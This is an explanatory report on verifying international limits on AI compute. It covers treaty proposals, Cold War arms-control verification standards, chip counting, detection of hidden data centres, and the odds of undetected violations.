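# Judging the significance of undetected violations of AI compute limits

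## Compute limits and the violations that may go unseen

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power that states, and the companies in them, may use for artificial intelligence. Several groups of researchers have proposed such limits to slow or stop the development of AI systems that humans might not be able to control. No published agreement between states contains one. Any agreement that did would face an old problem in arms control. Inspectors and intelligence agencies cannot look everywhere, so a party might cheat undetected, and the others must decide beforehand how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. The answer depends on how much computing power a violator could hide, what it could build with that power, how close the product would be to use, and how soon anyone would notice.

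### What the limits count

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. A computer gives the model an example, usually a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually then train the model further on chosen examples or scored tasks, in a shorter stage called post-training, which includes fine-tuning. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer questions or write code. "Compute" means the computing work in any of these stages, and also the chips that can do it.

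The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The first is an amount and the second is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The similar names cause a fair amount of confusion, since some proposals limit FLOP and others limit FLOP/s.

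Chips differ in speed, so it helps to convert them into a common unit. The usual one is the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The same H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an agreement would also have to specify the number format. In practice, chips in a large run are idle much of the time while they wait for data. If they achieve 40% of their rated speed, which is a reasonable assumption, one H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^22 a year.

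For scale, outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Why anyone would limit chips rather than ideas

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to limit. An algorithm, for example, can be sent by email. Chips are easier to limit because they are physical objects that few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of sites could in principle count every new AI chip as it is produced.

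Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 draws about one megawatt. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside, but detection becomes much harder well before a site is that small.

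Proponents of compute limits admit a weakness in the approach. Compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, which is what the parties fear, and the relation between the two changes over time. With algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute), a ceiling fixed today permits more capable systems each year. Training methods that need little communication between sites, or that work on consumer graphics cards, would make forbidden work less dependent on conspicuous buildings. So the parties need to lower the limit regularly, add a rule on research, or both.

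### Four kinds of limit

The most familiar compute limit is a cap on the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any new run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could train freely below 10^22.

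With a cap only on training runs, someone could still take an existing large model and make it more capable, or adapt it to a forbidden use, with a fraction of the compute used to train the original. This is the reason for a separate, lower cap on post-training.

Both of those rules govern what people do with chips, which nobody can observe without knowing where the chips are. A cap on unmonitored hardware addresses this problem. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips running at 40% of rated speed perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The hardware rule thus keeps any single unmonitored cluster from approaching the training cap in a useful time, but it does not stop many such clusters from doing so together.

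The remaining kind is a duty to declare. Each party would list its chips and data centres on joining, and most existing hardware would enter the system this way. This duty makes some otherwise harmless conduct a violation, because a state that leaves a data centre off its list breaks the agreement whatever the data centre does.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give figures. The four are the draft treaty and the 2025 versions of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The figures below come from their comparison.

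| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Rule on post-training | Monitoring or licence for runs from | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 |
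| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | No figure | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence from 10^18 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. By the estimate for GPT-4, the two lower caps would forbid a repeat of that 2023 run, while the 10^27 cap would allow one fifty times as large. Scher and colleagues set their cap low because they want to halt the advance of general AI capabilities, perhaps for decades, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would violate their treaty, but its size alone would not require a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's scheme.

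The speed limits in the last column convert to about 10,000 H100-equivalents for Miotti and colleagues and 100,000 for Aguirre. They mainly slow training runs down. Even with every chip at its full rated speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes a little over three years at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, and 116 days at Aguirre's limit of 10^20. A state that kept to the speed limit but planned to break the cap on runs would therefore give other states much more time to notice under Miotti and colleagues' scheme than under Aguirre's.

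### Broken, detected, harmful

Arguments about AI verification tend to confuse three questions: whether a state has broken a rule, whether other states would find out, and whether the violation would harm them. A hypothetical case may help keep these questions separate.

Suppose a state has signed an agreement that uses Scher and colleagues' figures, and keeps 1,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared converted warehouse. It broke the agreement when the number of chips passed 16, but the violation might go undetected. The warehouse uses about a megawatt, and its air-cooled chillers look much like those on a hospital or a supermarket. An employee might reveal it, but satellite pictures probably would not.

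The harm depends on what the cluster is used for. If it forecasts the weather, the other parties have lost nothing yet, although the state could switch to training a model and, at 40% of the cluster's rated speed, complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. If it trained a model from scratch and continued for a second month, it would also exceed the cap on training runs. Yet the model would have used only about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and unless the state had much better methods than everyone else, it would likely be weaker than models anybody can download. If the state instead spent the two months post-training a stolen frontier model to attack power grids, it would use the same amount of compute and face the same chance of detection, but the other parties might have a great deal to fear.

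If inspectors found 20 undeclared chips in a university basement, they would have detected a real violation of the 16-chip rule, but not a worrying one. Conversely, a laboratory that discovered a far more efficient training method could stay under every compute cap and still produce what the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, so their treaty also restricts research into AI algorithms, and its inspectors would check that the medium-sized runs it allows use only approved methods.

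Finding one hidden cluster is a reason to suspect more, and one could object that the separation is too neat because any deliberate concealment shows bad intent and is serious whatever its size. But this objection applies only to violations that somebody has found. The other parties cannot infer a state's intentions from a cluster they do not know about, or hold it against the state. Before they sign, they can ask how large a breach inspectors could miss and whether a breach of that size would hurt them. The answer is satisfactory if they can detect any violation large enough to matter in time to deny the violator its benefit, a standard known in arms control as effective verification.

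Critics object that AI agreements are unverifiable because some chips will always escape the count. They may well be right about the chips, but their objection also leaves open whether the missing chips number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands, and what someone could do with them.

### The politics in late 2026

Some domestic laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. A 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the developers that must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws create duties that companies owe to their own regulators, but they don't cap compute or create obligations between states.

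American export controls restrict China's compute without its consent, so China breaks no promise when it gets round them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Washington tightened these controls on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

The US and Chinese governments are still at the stage of talking about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China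 plan AI incident channel* thought that a system for reporting incidents was possible but that comprehensive AI governance was not under consideration. By 11 November, the plan was to share testing methods and create a direct alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders then met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Back in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. None of the written statements from the talks mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US,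 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details. In these accounts, neither side describes a limit on compute.

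UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date of the November round as 27 November. But in early December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two sides, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The same article reports that senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected slowing frontier development. One of them, Gong Ke, wanted the two governments to get the incident channel working, and said that they would first have to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report.

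## The arms-control standard of a significant violation

When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear missiles in the late 1960s, the Soviets refused to allow inspections on their territory. Each side relied instead on its own satellites, radar and electronic eavesdropping, which diplomats call national technical means. American officials had to explain to a sceptical Senate how much Soviet cheating these tools could miss, and why the country could tolerate it. The term "effective verification" comes from that long argument.

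### From "adequate" to "effective"

President Nixon told his delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that an agreement must be "adequately verifiable", according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Congress put the word "adequate" into law in 1977. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

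Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended the second SALT treaty on this basis. He said the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Cheating too small to detect would make no military difference and would hardly be worth the political risk, while larger-scale cheating would be detected in time for a response. One senator objected to the word "adequately", saying that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband told her he had been adequately faithful. SIPRI pointed out that the senator had confused a standard for monitoring with a standard for behaviour. Brown thought the United States would be safe even if it missed a little cheating, which did not mean he found such cheating acceptable.

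The Reagan administration dropped the "adequate" verification standard and revived the "effective" one. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that the administration had found the verification provisions of SALT II and a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests too weak and wanted more on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first head of the US arms control agency, also wanted treaties that led to fewer ambiguous situations, because an unclear case leaves suspicion even after the parties have resolved it.

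### Nitze's definition

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave "effective verification" its usual meaning while defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A week later, Nitze told the National Press Club that verification should show, in time for a response, whether the other side had passed the limits "in any militarily significant way". The speech is in a declassified file, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

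In the best-known wording, which is slightly fuller, the United States must detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributed this wording to Nitze's testimony on the INF Treaty. *Presidential Report to the Congress*, by Hafemeister, a physicist who worked for the committee, quotes it from the committee's 1992 report on a later treaty.

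Military significance determines which violations count. A single missile in a barn would break the treaty, but it would matter only if the Soviet Union could do something useful with it in a war. The deadline for detecting a violation "in time" depends on how long the response takes. If the violator would benefit after three years and the response takes two, the monitors have one year to detect the violation. An effective response must be more than a protest. Denying the benefit means leaving the violator no better off than if it had complied, whether or not anyone punishes it.

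Apart from that last element, Nitze's "effective" verification is hard to distinguish from Carter's "adequate" verification. In 1985 SIPRI interpreted the change from "adequate" to "effective" as a defeat for those who cared only about militarily significant cheating. Two years later Nitze defended much the same view as theirs, but with far more inspection to support it.

Nitze acknowledged that he could not guarantee that the Soviet Union would not hide a missile somewhere. Only a right to inspect any place at any time would offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American territory. The government thus accepted a greater risk of missing Soviet cheating to protect its own secrets. Nitze told the Senate that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence", as quoted by Podvig and Woolf (2019) in *Monitoring, Verification,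 & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition when he defended START, a treaty that cut long-range missiles and bombers. He added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Christopher Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the combination the "Nitze-Baker standard" and thinks it is the closest anyone has come to offering an official test.

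### Why imperfect verification could be enough

The argument behind the standard has four premises:

1. No regime can detect every violation.
2. Violations below some size cannot change the parties' security.
3. Monitors can find larger violations in time.
4. A response can then cancel the violator's gain.

If all four are true, a state can safely sign a treaty that it cannot fully verify.

Let M be the smallest violation that would harm the other parties if they did nothing, and let D be the largest violation that a state could hide until it was too late to respond. The argument works only if D is smaller than M. If a state could hide 50 missiles, the others are safe if it would need 500 to change the balance, but not if it would need only 20. Brown in effect claimed that D was well below M for Soviet strategic forces. Many objections to the standard are reasons to think that D is larger,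 or M smaller, than officials assume.

Harm does not begin abruptly at one size of violation. SIPRI describes a smoother measure, which defines risk as the probability that a violation succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. In arbitrary units, a violation with a 90% chance of success that would do 1 unit of damage has a risk of 0.9, while one with a 5% chance that would do 100 units has a risk of 5. The second deserves more attention even though it will probably fail. But nobody has a good way to measure the damage or compare it with the benefits of having a treaty, so officials have mostly used the cruder idea of a threshold.

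### Objections to the argument

Everyone accepts that some cheating will go unnoticed, and the INF Treaty soon provided an example. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. The United States had not known until then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had such missiles. According to Hafemeister, there were 72 of them. Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. The missiles had gone undetected even though Nitze had described the treaty's safeguards as the most comprehensive and intrusive in the history of arms control (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). They amounted to about 4% of the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed, and their discovery did not upset the military balance. It helped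 that the Soviet Union was losing control of its allies at the time, since the same discovery in 1983 might have caused much more alarm.

Some critics were more pessimistic about detection and liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI dismissed this as a tautology, since it would be true whether the Soviet Union had hidden a thousand missiles or none. The remark is still a fair warning that failing to find violations does not prove there are none. But better inspections cannot satisfy a critic who would accept no evidence of compliance, and that critic's objection would apply to every treaty.

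The claim that small violations are harmless is weaker, because they can add up. A hidden, container-sized site with 100 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of rated speed, would need about 290 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the cap on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A hundred such sites could do it in about three days if they could share one run without losing efficiency, an assumption that favours the violator. But each extra site gives inspectors another chance to find one. If they had only a 2% chance of finding any given site in a year, and these chances were independent, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the hundred. Finding one would not lead them to the other 99. James Baker's addition is useful here because inspectors applying it would treat a minor discovery as a possible part of something larger.

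During the Cold War, some people also objected that even small violations reveal bad intent. SIPRI describes a "legalistic" school in Washington that regarded a treaty as a contract and every breach as a measure of good faith. Its members worried that a state might commit minor breaches to test whether anyone would object. Nitze's standard does not require governments to ignore minor breaches they discover. Podvig and Woolf expect that both Washington and Moscow would have demanded an explanation for such a breach, and they regard the standard as guidance for designing verification.

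A state that successfully hides one warehouse also learns where inspectors do not look, and may hide something bigger next time. This is a reason to look for small violations even when they do no harm. But SIPRI notes that the legalistic approach requires much closer monitoring and produces more false alarms, which strain the treaty.

How much cheating is harmless also depends on how many weapons the treaty leaves in place. In 2009, Ford assumed that China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons and thought that secretly producing material for another 30 would not entirely upend the strategic balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, producing material for even one or two would be serious. If the world had abolished nuclear weapons, the first hidden one would be militarily significant immediately.

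American senators debated a milder version of this problem in 2010, when they considered New START, a treaty that limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. Cheating that equals 10% of a large arsenal might equal 50% of a smaller one, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010). In *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee accepted that a Russian breakout might matter more as arsenals shrank. But military leaders had assured the committee that a breakout from New START was unlikely to be militarily significant.

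Many compute limits are bans, but a ban can still have a harmless margin if its drafters set the limit well below the point of danger. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be five times Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP but only a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would probably be much closer to the level its drafters consider dangerous, so a fivefold breach would be harder to dismiss. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve.

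Whether monitors can find larger violations in time depends on what they are looking for. Brown could rely on the scale of strategic weapons programmes. Dewey objected that missiles were becoming smaller and more mobile, that the factories could pass for ordinary industrial buildings, and that American satellites concentrated on a few important areas of the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) similarly argued that a treaty covering small, concealable nuclear weapons would need a higher standard of verification than New START. Brown's reasoning applies fairly well to a hidden computing site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of its power supply and cooling, but not to one with 100.

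The remaining objection is that nobody may act on what the monitors find. Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", and Dewey, who cites it, complained that Moscow had faced almost no consequences for its violations. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed to react effectively since 1961, and warned against signing another treaty without penalties. Heritage's later *Verification and the New START Treaty* described the worst case as a treaty that is hard to verify, restricts the complying state and leaves it little ability to deny a cheater the benefit of cheating. If the public also believes that verification works, the government may neglect other ways to protect itself.

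Podvig and Woolf reply that American and Russian negotiators normally designed treaties to withstand a significant violation and leave enough time for a response. The Senate committee also wanted to commit the president in advance. If Russia violated New START seriously enough to threaten national security, he would have to seek an urgent meeting with Moscow and then report to the Senate on how he would redress the damage. These measures give a government the means to respond and make inaction embarrassing, but they cannot force it to act, so the critics are right that Nitze's standard depends on political will as well as on inspections.

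### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A dispute over a radar in Siberia shows how widely people can disagree about the military significance of a clear violation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned each superpower from defending its whole country against missiles. It allowed each to defend two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. Large radars were a particular concern because one that could track missiles flying over the country might also guide interceptors towards them. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards.

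In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Dewey put it 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and wrote that it faced across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. He wrote that American intelligence had missed the radar for about 18 months because it did not know to look for one.

Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 were not convinced. They agreed that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, but largely agreed that it was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was an early-warning radar, which the Soviet Union had apparently put there because the location was convenient. In their view, the United States did not need to take specific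 steps to deny the Soviet Union a benefit. Hafemeister also calls the radar a clear-cut violation without military significance.

Dewey, however, listed the radar among the Soviet violations that were militarily significant. He published his paper in August 1987, a few weeks before The New York Times reported on the visit to the site, and the technical evidence now favours his opponents. But he judged the radar together with a new mobile missile and other Soviet work on strategic defence, and concluded that the Soviet Union was gaining steadily from its violations. Someone could accept that the radar was useless for shooting down missiles and still wonder what else its builders were planning.

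The dispute was serious despite the radar's lack of military value. The United States raised the matter in 1983 in the treaty's consultative commission and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the whole radar. American officials reportedly warned that it would otherwise be hard to conclude START and get it through the Senate. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the demand in September 1989. The Reagan administration also had a political motive for pressing the accusation, because it wanted to build a national missile defence, which the ABM Treaty did not allow.

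Two decades later, by contrast, the United States chose not to make an issue of what Podvig and Woolf think was arguably a militarily significant violation of START by Russia. The treaty prohibited Russia from adding warheads to existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Their reason is that this allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not have deployed otherwise. The two governments agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would be enough to tell the types apart. The strength of a government's protest is therefore a poor measure of how much a violation matters.

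### Where the four tests come from

"Military significance" can refer to how much the violator has, what it could do with it, how soon it could use it, or whether the other parties would know in time. It is clearer to consider these separately, as tests of quantity, capability, readiness and warning time.

The official definitions above do not list these four tests together. The US arms control agency published a different set of four factors for judging whether verification was adequate: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other states could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring.

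The four tests come from separate practices. Nuclear inspectors judge quantity against the approximate amount of material needed for one bomb. The visitors to Krasnoyarsk assessed capability. Nitze appealed to readiness when he argued that Soviet crews could not test or train with hidden missiles without being noticed. Warning time is part of Nitze's definition, and in 2010 the Senate committee made it a condition by asking the president to certify every year that the United States would have timely warning of a Russian breakout from New START.

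### Applying the standard to AI

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines whether states could verify rules on training large AI models with thousands of specialised chips. He argues that they must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably. Otherwise, a state will have less reason to fear detection and more reason to cheat before others do, and the others will be less likely to stop it. He similarly describes nuclear verification at its best as aiming to detect any violation quickly, with a high enough probability to deter it.

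The historical record Baker describes is fairly encouraging. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities, most famously in Iraq, although in every case the programme was exposed or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules would be no harder than those states have already managed. That preparation includes ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial system whose gaps states could close quickly. The record can only include failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the true record may be worse.

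Baker's emphasis on deterrence differs slightly from Nitze's emphasis on response. A 50% chance of detection might be enough to deter a cautious government. But if a reckless government violated the agreement anyway, the other parties would have no warning half the time. Nitze's standard is more demanding in this respect, since it requires that the other parties be safe even if deterrence fails.

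The standard may not suit AI, mainly because it developed between two states with huge and roughly equal arsenals. SIPRI explains that Brown's double bind depended on this parity. Since each side already had so many weapons, changing the balance would have taken an effort too large to hide. Podvig and Woolf also think the balance may have been robust enough to withstand some cheating.

A lead in AI might be harder to absorb. If a hidden system could speed up the research needed to build its successor, a small lead could grow, and the others might discover it too late to catch up. In that case even a small violation could be significant. Leads in AI may also fade quickly, because rivals copy each other's methods or steal the models. Nobody yet knows whether leads grow or fade, and Nitze's standard is much easier to meet if they fade.

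Parties to a compute agreement could preserve a kind of parity by keeping their declared chips under monitoring. If a state secretly trained a model for a year on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of their rated speed, the run would use about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Another state with a million monitored H100-equivalents could repeat the run in under four days, if it had the data and the methods and did not have to rebuild its data centres first.

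Such a response might satisfy a government whose main fear is falling behind its rival. But many people want compute limits because they fear that humans could not control the system at all. If that is the danger, the response would not help, because the second state would have built another dangerous system. The other parties would have to stop the hidden project before it succeeded, so they would need to detect it earlier.

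## Estimating violations that nobody has detected

Effective verification depends on D, the largest violation that a state could hide until it was too late to respond. Inspectors don't know where hidden clusters are, so they can only estimate how much hidden computing is consistent with their evidence. One way is to count the chips that factories have produced, subtract those with known owners, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. Another is to estimate how likely it is that someone would have found a hidden site of a given size by now.

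### Counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough count from public data in July 2026. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, analysts could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could be traced with further work, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

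The figure of one million is a judgement about how far the tracing could go, and it is a very loose bound. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose data the estimate uses, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre by computing power, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If one state held all the missing chips, and they were as fast as H100s, it would secretly have about as much computing power as Colossus 2. At 40% of rated speed, the chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in any of the proposals, in 29 days. This is very unlikely, since the missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners with nothing to hide, but the count alone does not rule it out.

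Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also be unknown. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips. By November 2026, its database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and its coverage is best in the United States.

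An agreement that required declarations and tracked new chips from the factory would make the count easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this tracking worked, the search for hidden sites would only have to find chips made before the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because a state might split a large training run among many modest sites that would not look suspicious.

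### How accurate the count would have to be

The unaccounted remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can exceed it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Nvidia chips owned by Oracle, a cloud company, from the category "Other". The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total, which is about as much as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for altogether. Limiting the remainder to 10,000 chips out of 20.2 million would require a count accurate to within 0.05%. No estimate from sales figures will achieve that, although a register of individual chips might.

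American export controls have tested chip accounting in practice, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that smugglers had brought nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the report estimates a higher true total, with a median of 660,000 and a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, the documented cases account for less than half of the smuggled chips.

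Smuggling also makes the million-chip bound less reliable. A chip whose first buyer is known and respectable can still end up somewhere else, so some of the 15.7 million "traced" chips may not be where their owners claim. Regular inspections would help, because inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre.

Comparing independent records can sometimes expose a gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Scher and colleagues' figure for the price of 16 H100-equivalents implies about $31,000 each, so the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000. Epoch AI is right to say only that the discrepancy is consistent with smuggling, because two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

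A different check is to estimate the same total by two methods. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the work that its AI industry does. The day before, a colleague had estimated about 2.7 million by adding up shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented foreign capacity. This agreement provides limited reassurance, because the analyst already knew the colleague's figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork. Even if both methods were sound, their estimates differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough to hide a covert project.

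### Searching for sites

Searching for buildings works best where chip counts are too imprecise to help. A million missing chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, and it is hard to imagine intelligence agencies overlooking such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody is trying to hide them, sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts.

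Their reasoning relies mainly on the cooling equipment, which is easy to see. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Such a site needs only 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building of that size is unusual enough to justify a closer look. Smaller sites lack this visible sign, and there are many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other American businesses use about as much electricity as a 100-chip site. If a screening method wrongly flagged one in a thousand of two million such buildings, inspectors would have to visit 2,000 innocent businesses.

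Active concealment changes the result considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that they did not study active concealment in depth, so the range is very uncertain.

Even the figure of 10,000 for sites that nobody is hiding depends on a single public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that the program always misses small sites, since a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

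Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But Epoch AI has found that some of Amazon's standard data centres hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, although it expects this design to become less viable as chips generate more heat. The 10,000 figure is best treated as a provisional estimate of what outsiders can see, and it would be a mistake to write it into a treaty as a measured value.

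### What silence proves

Detection probability is the chance that a regime finds a violation of a given size within a given time. Nuclear safeguards similarly use the chance that inspectors detect the diversion of a set amount of material, called the significant quantity. If inspectors find nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a state is innocent by combining the detection probability with the prior probability, which is how likely a violation seemed before they looked. A 70% detection probability therefore does not mean that the state is 70% likely to be innocent.

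Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They have two independent ways of looking for it. Each has a 70% chance of finding such a cluster within a year and never gives a false alarm. After a year, neither has found anything.

Imagine 1,000 states in this position, of which 200 are cheating and 800 are not. The first method misses 30% of the cheats, which leaves 60, and the second misses 30% of those, which leaves 18. Inspectors have therefore found nothing in 818 states, and 18 of them, or 2.2%, are cheating. In symbols, where p is the prior probability and m is the chance that every method misses a real violation:

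P(violation | silence) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Here p is 0.2 and m is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The lack of any detection reduces the probability of a violation from 20% to about 2%.

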